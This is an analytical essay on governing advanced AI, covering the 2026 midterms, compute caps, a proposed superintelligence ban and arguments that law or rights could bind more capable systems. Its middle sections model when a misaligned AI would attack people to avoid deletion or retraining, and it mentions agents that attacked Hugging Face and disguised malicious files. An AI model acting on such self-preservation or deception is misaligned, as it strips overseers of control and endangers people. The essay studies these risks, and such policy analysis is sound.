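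According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll expected AI to do society more harm than good. Lau and colleagues report that more than half said in the same poll that AI and data centres strongly influenced their choice of candidate. The Democrats won both houses of Congress, and some of their incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. The new House members include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote state AI laws in California and Colorado.

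Money still had some effect. Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups that wants light regulation, spent at least $54 million, and NDTV Profit counts 41 winners among its 48 candidates, with two races still uncalled. Its opponent, Public First, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. These counts overstate Leading the Future's influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. But it helped defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a June primary, even though Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him.

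The industry also became more cautious about spending openly. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries and put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. If they held back because they expected their support to embarrass candidates, they have lost some of their power as donors.

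The result is weak evidence that voters want highly capable AI to be controlled. Polls before the election found that AI did not yet rank high among the issues that decided people's votes, which is hard to reconcile with the exit poll. Voters asked directly about AI may overstate its importance, and the Democrats had other advantages in an election largely about Trump and the economy. Colorado Politics' *AI is already reshaping US politics at every level* (2026) reports that much of the anger concerned electricity bills, jobs and local data centres. A law that addressed those complaints might do nothing about internal deployment.

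*Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a similar point about local ballot measures against data centres. Most passed, but 21 of the successful ones were in Ohio, and they ranged from outright bans to zoning requirements. The institute also sees no sign that AI disinformation disrupted the election. This is modest evidence against the fear that persuasive AI would quickly overwhelm voters, though a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

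Public pressure does not automatically turn into rules. KIOS's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) described federal legislation in June as stalled despite agreement between the parties that Congress should do more. After the election, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take over part of their work. Public First, which campaigns for stricter rules, gets money from Anthropic and from Amodei, so it relies partly on a company those rules would cover.

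The midterms show that wider use of AI can increase demand for regulation. But they test Kulveit and colleagues' argument only at an early stage, when people still earn most of the wages, pay much of the tax and staff the government.

### Regulators with AI of their own

Regulators can use capable AI too, which is probably the best answer to the first two mechanisms. A system that finds loopholes for a company can also look for them in a draft rule before it becomes law, as Liu and colleagues suggest. It can read a million pages of company records, check the claims in a lobbyist's submission, and prepare replies to routine legal motions.

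A company would have an advantage over its regulator even if both had the same AI tools, because the regulator has to find every serious loophole and the company needs only one. Suppose a rule has five serious loopholes, and each side's model has a 61% chance of finding any given one. If the two models' failures are independent, the company has a 74% chance of finding at least one loophole the regulator missed. If the regulator's model instead has a 90% chance of finding each loophole, the company's chance falls to 27%. It also falls if both sides use the same model, because they will tend to miss the same loopholes.

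Regulators therefore need access, including before release, to models at least as good as those companies use internally. Anthropic's promise of early access after the June suspension is a start, but it was part of a bargain with one company. Regulators also need enough computing power to use the models heavily, and staff with the skill and time to catch the models' mistakes, as METR's investigators had to.

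Regulators can get access to AI models more easily than they can get independence from the companies that supply them. If a regulator relies on a company's model to investigate that company, the company could withdraw the model, change it or see what the investigators are asking. Running a copy on government hardware would prevent most of this, and checking one developer's model with another's would help with the rest, but regulators would have to arrange both well before they need them.

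Using AI to keep up also brings back the problem of dependence. An agency that replaces its experts with AI saves money and works faster, but after a few years it may have nobody left who can do the work without it. It could then enforce a rule against the AI system only for as long as it could manage without that system. It would be safer for officials to use AI to search, read and draft, but make the decisions themselves and regularly practise working with it switched off. This would be slower and more expensive, so a government under pressure to cut costs might not do it.

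## Could law still bind systems more capable than people?

Highly capable AI systems might have their own reasons to obey the law, even when people can no longer force them to. If they don't, rules that come late in AI development look weak. People already rely on laws they couldn't enforce themselves. A pensioner can't force a bank to return her savings, but the bank's managers want courts to protect property and contracts in general because their own business depends on both.

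### Choosing a country to retire in

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that people should worry less about giving future machines the right values and more about sharing a good system of law with them. He compared this to choosing a country to move to. Someone who has to emigrate wants a place where she can find work, buy what she likes cheaply and not be robbed. She gives little thought to how the inhabitants answer surveys about their values. A retiree choosing a country no longer has skills to sell, but she still wants to be safe from robbery.

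Hanson thinks that once machines are vastly more capable than people, people will be like retirees, living on what they own and needing machines to respect their property. He expects this to go well if machines keep the peace with people using the same law they use among themselves. His reasoning seems to be that machines will need secure property to deal with one another, and robbing people would make their own property less secure.

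In a follow-up post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson recommends that people and machines live among each other and share institutions that treat them as similarly as possible. He accepts that richer machines could outbid people for scarce things, such as houses with a sea view. But he thinks modest savings could support many descendants, as long as property rights stay secure.

That proviso is the difficult part, because a legal system can protect most property while leaving one group out. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) quotes a historian's account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which took all of its victims' assets. Many of the victims were merchants from families that had converted from Judaism. Foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with Portuguese ones because they couldn't recover a loan from someone the Inquisition had imprisoned. The seizures damaged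 trade in general, as Hanson's argument would predict, but the Inquisition continued them.

The argument also holds only if there are many machines with separate interests. A million copies of one system with a shared goal might not need property law among themselves, so they could rob people without undermining anything they relied on.

### Why each side would attack

Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, a philosopher, use game theory to ask when peace would be in an AI system's interest. Their model covers systems that have goals people don't want, reason strategically and are moderately powerful, meaning roughly human-level, with wide margins on both sides. Such a system might win or lose a conflict with humanity.

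Under present law, an AI system is the property of the company that made it. If a system shares 40% of the company's goals, the company has a reason to replace it with one that shares 80%, and the courts and police would support the company. A system that foresees this has a reason to strike first, which gives people a further reason to shut it down. The company gets most of the benefit from a shutdown, while everyone shares the risk of retaliation.

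In the model, people and an AI system each choose to attack or ignore the other. An attack by people includes deleting, retraining or totally controlling the system. An attack by the system is anything that stops people from pursuing their own goals. In each cell below, the system's payoff comes first.

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
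| AI ignores people | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and so do people. This makes it a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by leaving each other alone.

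Only the order of the payoffs matters, and it depends on four assumptions: an attacker can gain by taking the other side's resources, attacks destroy some of those resources, attacking is better than being attacked, and a mutual attack destroys more than a one-sided one.

As calculated earlier, threats would not deter a system that already expects deletion, so Salib and Goldstein turn to rights, starting with a right not to be deleted. In their example, this right moves 1,500 from people to a system that obeys them. That is more than the 1,000 the system would get by fighting, and people keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the system alone.

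But this peace is fragile. If a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer can produce peace. People would have to give up at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, which would leave them with less than 3,000. People also only lose by respecting the right, so the system would have good reason to doubt that they will keep doing so.

### How trade could change the game

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. Courts could then enforce small bargains, such as a system inventing a vaccine in exchange for computing time to spend on its own goals. Salib and Goldstein don't expect people and AI systems to sign a contract not to attack each other, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it.

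Without enforceable contracts, even this exchange is a small prisoner's dilemma, because each side does best by taking what the other provides and giving nothing back. Contract law makes the cheat pay damages, so both sides do better by keeping the bargain. In the model, each completed exchange is worth 3 to each side, while a successful one-sided attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker. But an attack ends the game, whereas the two sides can trade repeatedly. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could get from an attack.

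The other two rights, to own property and to sue, make contracts worth having. If a system couldn't own property, its developer could confiscate whatever it earned. If it couldn't sue, people could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted their terms. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems rights to reproduce, to improve themselves or to comprehensive privacy, because each could upset the balance of power or hide a change in it. They make no firm recommendation on political rights.

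Some evidence for a link between trade and peace comes from studies of people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But the groups in these studies had similar abilities, whereas people and highly capable AI would not.

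### What the result depends on

Both sides must expect trade to last. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance after each exchange that trade ends for good, perhaps because people revoke the rights or the developer replaces the system. The whole future of trade is then worth 3 / 0.001 = 3,000 on average, and no number of exchanges will bring it up to 5,000. The model ignores discounting, which means giving less weight to later gains, and Salib and Goldstein are too optimistic when they say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges were needed.

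With these payoffs, trade is worth more than a one-sided attack only if the chance that trade ends is below 0.06% per exchange. That is about 20% a year if the two sides trade daily, and about 3% a year if they trade weekly. A chance as low as 3% seems hard to guarantee when developers replace their models within months.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the two sides also can't know in advance which exchange will be the last. If they did, each would want to attack then rather than collect one more small gain. Expecting this, each would want to attack slightly earlier, and the same reasoning would apply to every exchange back to the first.

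In the model, an attacker also ends up with a total of 5,000 whenever it attacks, as if it lost everything it had earned from trade. This assumption matters in the three-round version of the game in the article's appendix, where each exchange is worth 4 and a one-sided attack is worth 10. Three exchanges bring 12, so trading to the end is better than attacking. But if a side could keep the 8 it had earned from two exchanges and then attack, it would get 18.

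A war would destroy some of the winner's wealth, but probably not all of it. If the winner keeps most of its earnings, past trade does little to prevent an attack, and the incentive for peace depends on how much trade still lies ahead. Two sides could trade peacefully for decades and still fight once one of them expected trade to stop being useful. Salib and Goldstein reply that a system able to win a conflict would start one only if it also expected to gain more from winning than from further trade. This is a good reply as long as further trade is valuable.

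Even then, peace isn't guaranteed. The new game has two stable outcomes, one in which both sides trade and one in which both attack. Each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With the article's payoffs for attacking, one can work out how much suspicion peace could survive:

| Value of lasting trade to each side | Trading is better if the chance of being attacked is below |
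|---|---|
| 5,100 | 9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 83% |

Salib and Goldstein would reduce suspicion by granting the rights early, while people could still take everything that AI systems produce. Giving up some of that value would be a believable sign that people meant to cooperate. But they also argue that early rights carry little risk because people would unite to override them after a frightening incident. These arguments conflict, because rights that people can easily revoke do less to reassure an AI system.

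### Would people have anything left to sell?

The incentive to trade disappears if people have nothing useful to offer an AI system. Salib and Goldstein answer with the economic idea of comparative advantage. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, while an accountant would take an hour and charge $300. Although the lawyer is faster, she saves $200 by hiring the accountant and using the half hour to work for her clients. In the same way, a system that was better than people at everything might still pay them to maintain its servers so it could use its computing time for something more valuable.

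This works if the system is short of computing time, since people don't need AI chips to live. It fails if the system is short of energy, because people use energy too, and the system could do the same work as people with less of it. Salib and Goldstein accept that such a system would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power production and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope that greater capability would ease the shortage, for instance by making fusion power work.

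Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that people could live on their wages. *Seek Peace, Not Values* mentions that after cars arrived, most horses could not earn enough to pay for their upkeep. A system deciding whether to attack would also compare the value of people's work with the value of everything they own.

Salib and Goldstein also think that trade with people can become more valuable as a system grows more capable, because each hour of its computing time is worth more. The paper on human-AI mutualism discussed earlier predicts that the gains from such trade will shrink towards zero. Both could be right about different stages. A system's time might become more valuable for years while it still preferred to give some jobs to people, and then cheap robots could take over those jobs.

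### Could rights make things worse?

An AI system that can own property can also save and invest. Suppose AI systems start with 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 50% a year while people's grows by 5%. After 20 years, people would be more than two and a half times as rich as they were at the start, but AI systems would own about 93% of all wealth. Hanson would point out that for many things people want, absolute wealth matters more than relative wealth. But the AI systems could also pay for lobbying, lawyers and weapons, and might eventually change the law that protects people's remaining 7%.

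Salib and Goldstein think rights would increase the danger only if a system was moderately powerful when it received them, used them to gain power, and gained so much that it no longer feared or needed people. To prevent this, they would attach duties to the rights. A system could lose money or be banned from certain transactions if it improved itself without human oversight or bought weapons or political influence. It might also have to report what it used its computing power for. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the system escape control, since the violation might not have harmed anyone yet.

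They also suggest keeping conflict damaging to AI systems. An off-switch that worked only some of the time would help, as would a way to cripple advanced chip production in an emergency.

The duties would reduce the danger if officials could enforce them, but a system might be better at hiding violations than officials are at finding them. The duties also conflict with Hanson's advice to treat people and machines alike. If the rules that restrain AI systems are separate from ordinary property law, a powerful system could have those rules repealed without weakening any law it needs. Salib and Goldstein answer the general worry that the strong will ignore the law by pointing out that judges, police and companies mostly follow written rules, even when they could see advantages in doing something else. That is true of human officials, but it is less reassuring if AI systems do most of the judging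 and policing.

Salib and Goldstein think the risk is worth taking because, in their model, conflict is "practically assured" without rights, so granting rights can't make it more likely. The evidence from 2026 doesn't establish that conflict is so certain. Nobody has reported that the AI models suspended in June resisted, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test. Salib and Goldstein would answer, fairly, that today's systems are too weak to count, but then their claim depends on the payoffs in their model. If the chance of conflict without rights were only 20%, rights that let AI systems grow richer and stronger could well raise it.

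### Systems built to obey the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors propose that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal acts. Salib and Goldstein describe this as training systems to have an internal motive to comply, whereas their own plan provides external incentives by letting people sue AI systems. If the training worked, a system would obey the law even when it could profit from breaking it and nobody could punish it. Its compliance would not depend on people having anything to sell or any chance of winning a fight against it.

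If a system were trained to obey whatever law is in force, laws passed after its training would be much easier to apply. The government would not need to threaten the system or bargain with it, because it would already be disposed to comply. This would hold even for an order to delete it, which a system that obeyed only for the sake of future trade would have the most reason to resist. A law-following system would also refuse unlawful orders from its owner, which would restore a check on armies and tax offices that use it.

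The main difficulty is building a system that cares about obeying the law. Developers might instead build one that cares about not getting caught, and if it recognises tests, it could behave in them just as a law-abiding system would. Current training also seems to fall well short of what is needed, since some agents attacked Hugging Face even though they recognised that this was outside their task.

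It is easier to check whether a system has followed a written rule than whether it has good values. A tax inspector, for example, can establish whether a company paid what it owed without judging its directors' character. This is a practical advantage of aiming for systems that obey the law, but it applies only to conduct that inspectors can see.

Even a sincerely law-abiding system could undermine the purpose of a law by exploiting loopholes, as the model in the experiment with closed regulations did, or by lobbying for laws that suited its goals. Its designers would also have to decide which country's laws it should obey when those laws conflict, and whether it should obey a government that had taken power illegally. The design would probably need constitutional limits on what officials may order.

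### When would each version hold?

Hanson's version holds if there are many AI systems with separate interests, they need property law to deal with one another, and they would lose more by excluding people from that law than people's property is worth. It doesn't require people to be useful as workers. The third condition is the most doubtful, because people would be easy to identify as a group. But if AI systems had lent people money and owned shares in the same companies, robbing people would also hurt some of those systems, which would then have a reason to object.

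Salib and Goldstein's version holds if both sides expect to gain more from trade than from victory, see no definite end to that trade, and don't strongly suspect each other of planning an attack. These conditions could hold for systems well beyond human ability, as long as the systems still needed something from people or had something to fear from them. They would fail for a system that could defeat people with almost no loss to itself and had no use for their work. Salib and Goldstein accept that granting rights to such a system would make no difference.

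The law-following version could hold at any level of capability, but only if the training works and the motive to obey survives later changes to the system. The system's successors would need the same motive, especially if the system helps to build them. People would also have to keep control of the legislatures and courts that decide what the law is.

The versions also have different deadlines. Salib and Goldstein would grant rights before the first AI system reaches moderate power, and earlier if AI systems can already benefit from using them. A motive to obey the law has to be in place before a system becomes able to resist retraining, which could happen while its developer is still testing it.

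## Can rules made early shape what gets built?

A system can't resist a rule that stops a company from building it. The undermining argument therefore doesn't apply to a rule that takes effect before training, at least for that system. This is why Scherer's observation matters in practice. He notes that even if finished AI systems are hard to control, directing their development is no harder.

At this stage there are also few developers, and what they need is hard to hide. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. ASML alone makes the machines that etch the relevant chips, TSMC manufactures the vast majority of the chips, and a few firms such as Nvidia design them. A government that wants to limit training can therefore start with these few companies.

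Early design choices also tend to last. Most language models still use the transformer, a design from 2017, and companies have since built chips and software around it. A rule that changed such a choice at the start would have required little rework, and later systems would have inherited the change. Business models can become hard to change in the same way. Abiri (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Media*, warns against repeating the decades in which governments left social media and search engines unregulated while the companies behind them came to depend on holding people's attention.

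Another reason to act early is that, as Aguirre points out, a company that has spent heavily to develop a system will be under enormous pressure to use it, and others will be tempted to steal it.

Early rules avoid opposition from the systems they would govern, which don't exist yet, but the companies planning to build those systems can still lobby against the rules, with help from their current models. New rules also can't precede the models that companies already run, but the design of later models is still undecided, as is whether anyone will build a superintelligence.

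### Banning a class of system

Bengio and colleagues propose a ban on long-term planning agents. Regulators would estimate in advance what resources are enough to build a dangerous agent, rather than rely on tests of a finished one. Developers would have to report those resources, including large pretrained models that someone could turn into an agent. The ban would prevent developers from building the kind of system that the undermining argument describes, but would still allow systems that only imitate people or answer questions.

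Long-term planning is hard to regulate because companies build the ability into their models in small steps. They train a language model with reinforcement learning on tasks that last an hour, then a day, then a week. There is no clear point at which the model becomes a long-term planner, so regulators would have to choose a limit, and developers would have a reason to describe their systems as just under it.

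The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act defines its target by what a system can do. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. The bill would permanently ban building or deploying two kinds of artificial superintelligence, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The first is any system that outperforms people at most kinds of cognitive work. The second is any system that could work out how to destroy humanity or strip it of power, and then do so.

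The sponsors word the first definition in two ways. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That would cover highly capable systems that only equal skilled people. Their press release, reprinted by Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only systems that exceed human performance across most domains, which is closer to Stan's account of the bill.

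Under either wording, nobody can measure a system's abilities before it exists, so a developer might find out that it had built a superintelligence only after training it. The bill would then have a new Department of Artificial Intelligence supervise the system's destruction, but this step comes late and targets the kind of system most able to resist it.

The bill's pause would take effect earlier, starting at once for systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations and ending when the new department was fully staffed and had set safety rules. Until then, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems or deploy unreleased ones. Taken literally, that would also stop a company from retraining a released model to fix a dangerous flaw. The pause could last years, depending on how quickly Congress funded the department and officials hired its staff.

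The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar emphasises AI that builds better AI without human input. The list of characteristics is more useful than the main definition because a regulator can look for these abilities before a system becomes superintelligent. But the list may be too broad. A ban on systems that can deceive people might cover models already on sale, since some agents that attacked Hugging Face attached harmless-looking descriptions to malicious files.

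After the pause, companies would need the department's permission to build or sell advanced AI. People who recklessly broke some of the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry.

The bill is unlikely to pass, although some employees of AI companies support it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Democrats' victory in the midterms improved its prospects somewhat, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants the party to make a pause and a ban its priority from the first day. But pending bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. President Trump could also veto the bill, and he told the UN in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence".

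### Limiting compute and raising liability

Aguirre's plan relies mainly on measuring compute, which a regulator can do before a system is finished. He would limit any model to a total of 10²⁷ operations going into its output and to 10²⁰ operations per second while it runs. Developers would have to report their totals once they reached 10²⁵ operations or 10¹⁸ per second. By his rough conversion, 10¹⁸ operations per second corresponds to about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips running a model, so the 10²⁰ cap corresponds to about 100,000.

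The countries that host the computers would enforce these caps, partly through features built into the chips. Aguirre describes chips that work only with an approved list of other chips, which would limit the size of a cluster. Other designs would need a new licence after a certain number of operations and would stop without one. A regulator could also check where a chip is by timing its replies to a signal. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within ten milliseconds of the signal being sent can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away.

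The caps are meant to keep anyone from building a runaway superintelligence. Aguirre accepts that they are too blunt to rule out a smaller system that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, so he would discourage that combination through liability. The developers of such a system would pay for any harm it caused, even if they had not been careless, and a victim could claim the full amount from any one of the companies responsible. If a system lacked one of the three properties, its developers could claim a safe harbour and pay only if they were at fault. Judges could also halt work that clearly endangered the public.

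Liability is a weaker deterrent when a company could cause more damage than it can pay for. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is considering a system with a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company's expected loss from lawsuits is at most $10 billion. Aguirre would therefore make executives personally liable too, in some cases criminally. He concedes that liability is the wrong tool for preventing large-scale risks and that regulation must eventually replace it. Liability's advantage is that legislators could introduce it quickly, without first agreeing on detailed safety standards.

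In March 2026, Sanders proposed a much simpler limit on inputs, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. Inspectors could easily spot violations. But the act would not limit what existing data centres could train, and it would block new ones that would only have run harmless services.

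### Building something else

People may be more willing to accept a limit if they can still get most of what they want from AI. Aguirre would keep what he calls "Tool AI", which includes narrow systems of superhuman ability, general systems that only answer questions, and general systems at roughly human level. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about 1/100,000 of the operations used for GPT-4, so it would fall far below a cap on compute. Aguirre admits that some benefits, such as cures for diseases, would take longer.

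His three properties are hard to keep apart, as he acknowledges. Pushing one very far tends to increase the others, and it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. This seems to me the most serious problem with the plan, because companies already turn question-answering models into agents by connecting them to tools and letting them run on their own.

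In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and several colleagues proposed an AI design without autonomy. Their "Scientist AI" has no goals of its own in the world. One part generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. Scientists could use it to plan experiments. A company could use it to check a more ordinary agent by asking how likely each action is to cause serious harm and blocking any action whose probability of harm is above a limit. The limit would have to be very low, because an agent that took a million actions, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious harm, would be expected to cause about ten serious accidents.

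Governments could fund this kind of work, buy the results, or require developers to use such a system as a check. Funding alone doesn't stop other companies from making agents. Someone could also turn a Scientist AI into a crude agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and taking that action. Alternative designs therefore work better alongside a ban or strict liability than as a substitute for either.

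### How quickly does a compute limit wear out?

A fixed limit on compute weakens over time because developers learn to get the same capability from fewer operations. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, or slightly less than a threefold improvement a year. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition that found a 2.5-fold improvement a year. The table shows how many operations would be needed to reproduce a capability that takes 10²⁵ today. Its sixfold yearly improvement is a deliberately fast case.

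| Yearly improvement | After one year | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²² |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²¹ |

An H100 chip does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. At that speed, a run of 10²⁵ operations would occupy about 9,600 chips for 30 days. Two years later, reaching the same capability in 30 days would take about 1,070 chips if training efficiency improved threefold a year, or 270 if it improved sixfold a year. A university might have 270 of these chips, but only a large company is likely to have 9,600.

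This has already happened to some extent. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 does better than the original GPT-4 on most tests, but it used about a sixth of the compute and falls below the 10²⁵-operation line in both the EU AI Act and the Sanders bill. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A standard rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token times the number of training tokens. With the figures DeepSeek published for V3, this gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

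Regulators can lower the limit, and the House bill would have the head of the new department adjust it every year. But to keep covering the same capability, the limit would have to fall as fast as efficiency improves. The rule would then apply to more and more small organisations, and regulators would lose the advantage of having only a few developers to watch. Companies also keep many of their efficiency gains secret, so regulators might not know how far to lower the limit.

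A cap on compute can slow AI progress even if it becomes less effective over time. Suppose developers would otherwise use four times as much compute each year, while training became three times as efficient. Together, these would have the same effect as a twelvefold increase in compute. If a cap stopped the growth in compute, only the threefold efficiency gain would remain, and progress that would have taken one year would take about two years and three months. Aguirre expects compute caps to become harder to maintain over the next decade and presents them partly as a way to gain time.

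Caps on training also miss computation done after training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes how companies were getting better results by letting models reason for longer before they answer. The EU's 10²⁵ threshold and the 10²⁶ threshold in a US executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, both count operations used in training. Reasoning about a problem takes far fewer operations. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so ten million tokens of reasoning about one problem take about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or one five-millionth of the EU threshold.

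Caputo also reports growing evidence that pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, was reaching its limits. That now looks overstated, since Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay pretraining its next model would hardly matter if pretraining had stopped improving models. But his legal argument doesn't depend on that claim. If a developer can add capability after training, a count of training operations understates what the system can do. He recommends that regulators also monitor data, the compute used to run models, and new algorithms. Aguirre's cap on running speed partly addresses the same problem.

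### Could countries agree on a prohibition?

A ban in one country can move the banned work to another. In October 2025, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and thousands of others signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. The Sanders bill would have the new department work with the State Department towards international agreements to ban superintelligence. Casar told Roll Call that some in the tech industry oppose a mandatory American pause until such an agreement exists.

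Aguirre thinks the United States and China must each first decide, for its own reasons, not to build superintelligence. They could then negotiate an agreement, with inspections to assure each side that the other isn't cheating. He notes that great powers have rarely been stopped from developing a technology they badly want, though they sometimes choose to leave one alone, as they apparently have with cloned soldiers. *A Narrow Path*, a more centralised plan that he also supports, would put all frontier development under one international body.

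Verification is difficult because countries would keep most of the equipment they need to break the agreement. The same data centre can serve millions of customers one week and train a banned model the next. If a country with 100,000 H100 chips running permitted services expelled the inspectors and used every chip for training, it would reach Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ operations in about 290 days, or 29 days with a million chips. Efficiency gains would shorten the warning further. If training became three times as efficient each year, then after two years the country with 100,000 chips could train an equally capable model in about 32 days.

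Chips that stop working without a renewed licence would give other countries a way to respond to a government that cheats, provided it hadn't disabled the mechanism or made its own chips. Aguirre says the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version of these controls, and that inspectors would need only usage data, not access to the models. That might be enough for large, declared data centres, but a secret one with 270 chips would be much harder to find because it could fit in a single room.

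### What happened to earlier bans and design rules?

In October 1995, countries meeting in Vienna agreed a protocol against laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. It took effect in 1998. It bans using or transferring the weapons but not developing or making them, and it has no inspections. Even so, the Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser programme in autumn 1995, and no army is known to have made blinding lasers a regular part of its arsenal since. The case shows that a ban can stop a weapon before it spreads. But armies gave up little, because they had plenty of other ways to disable an enemy and kept lasers for aiming and temporary dazzling. A company or country that gave up the most capable AI would expect to lose far more.

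Recombinant DNA is a better example of rules changing a design. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to match safety precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. For riskier work, they wanted host bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. No suitable strain existed, so researchers at the University of Alabama bred one, and the US National Institutes of Health approved it in 1976. The institutes also turned the Asilomar principles into guidelines for the research they funded, then began relaxing them in 1979 as evidence accumulated that the danger was smaller than feared.

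The rule made researchers build a safer kind of organism and let the research continue, which resembles what Bengio and Aguirre want. But conditions were unusually good, because the scientists proposed the rules themselves, most depended on public money, and few had anything to sell yet. Frontier AI development is mostly private, and its developers are competing for large profits.

Congress set a more detailed design rule in the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. It required digital audio recorders to include a system that allowed copies of an original recording but not copies of those copies. Manufacturers complied, so the law changed the machines it covered, but it didn't cover general-purpose computers. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that a portable MP3 player also fell outside the Act, partly because it copied music from a computer's hard drive. A compute threshold could fail similarly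 if developers move to methods whose compute it doesn't count.

China's deep synthesis rules are the closest precedent because they concern AI itself. The government issued them on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they took effect in January 2023. They were largely a response to deepfakes, but they also covered text generation. Companies had to label some synthetic content, check users' identities, obtain consent before editing someone's face or voice, and register certain algorithms with the government.

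The 2022 rules soon needed an addition, and regulators published a draft on generative AI in April 2023. The final version took effect that August. Regulators could build on existing definitions and a registration system, which probably helped them move quickly. The 2022 rules governed the services that companies offered more than how capable the underlying models could become, so they provide little evidence about whether a ban on a class of system would hold.

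### Has a law changed how anyone trained an AI model?

Early rules have shaped what gets built in several documented cases, although in none of them did a company publicly give up building a more capable model because a law forbade it. The clearest case is the US export controls of October 2022, which restricted sales to China of powerful chips that also exchanged data with one another above a certain speed. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its leading chip with slower connections. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and designed the model so that each token was processed on only a few machines, which reduced the traffic between them.

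The controls therefore influenced the design of the H800 and, through it, the design of DeepSeek's model. They did not stop DeepSeek from producing a strong model, and its engineers may have learned to use chips more efficiently because of the extra effort. The US government banned sales of the H800 to China a year after the first controls, but by then Chinese companies had already bought many.

Privacy law has changed what data some companies train their models on. In August 2024, Ireland's data protection regulator took the social media company X to court over its use of Europeans' public posts to train its model Grok. X agreed to stop using posts it had collected over about three months. At the regulator's request, Meta also delayed training on its European users' posts that summer, then began in 2025 after giving people a way to object. There is no sign that these interventions made the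 models less capable in any way relevant to control.

China's rules on generative AI have had a more visible effect on how models behave. They require companies to use lawful training data and to keep models from producing content that the government forbids. A 2024 technical standard directs developers to sample each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. DeepSeek's R1 model avoids questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. It often does so even when people run the published weights on their own computers, so at least some of the censorship comes from training.

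It didn't last in every copy. In February 2025, a month after DeepSeek published R1's weights, the American company Perplexity released a version it had retrained to answer those questions.

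## Is it better to wait until the dangers are known?

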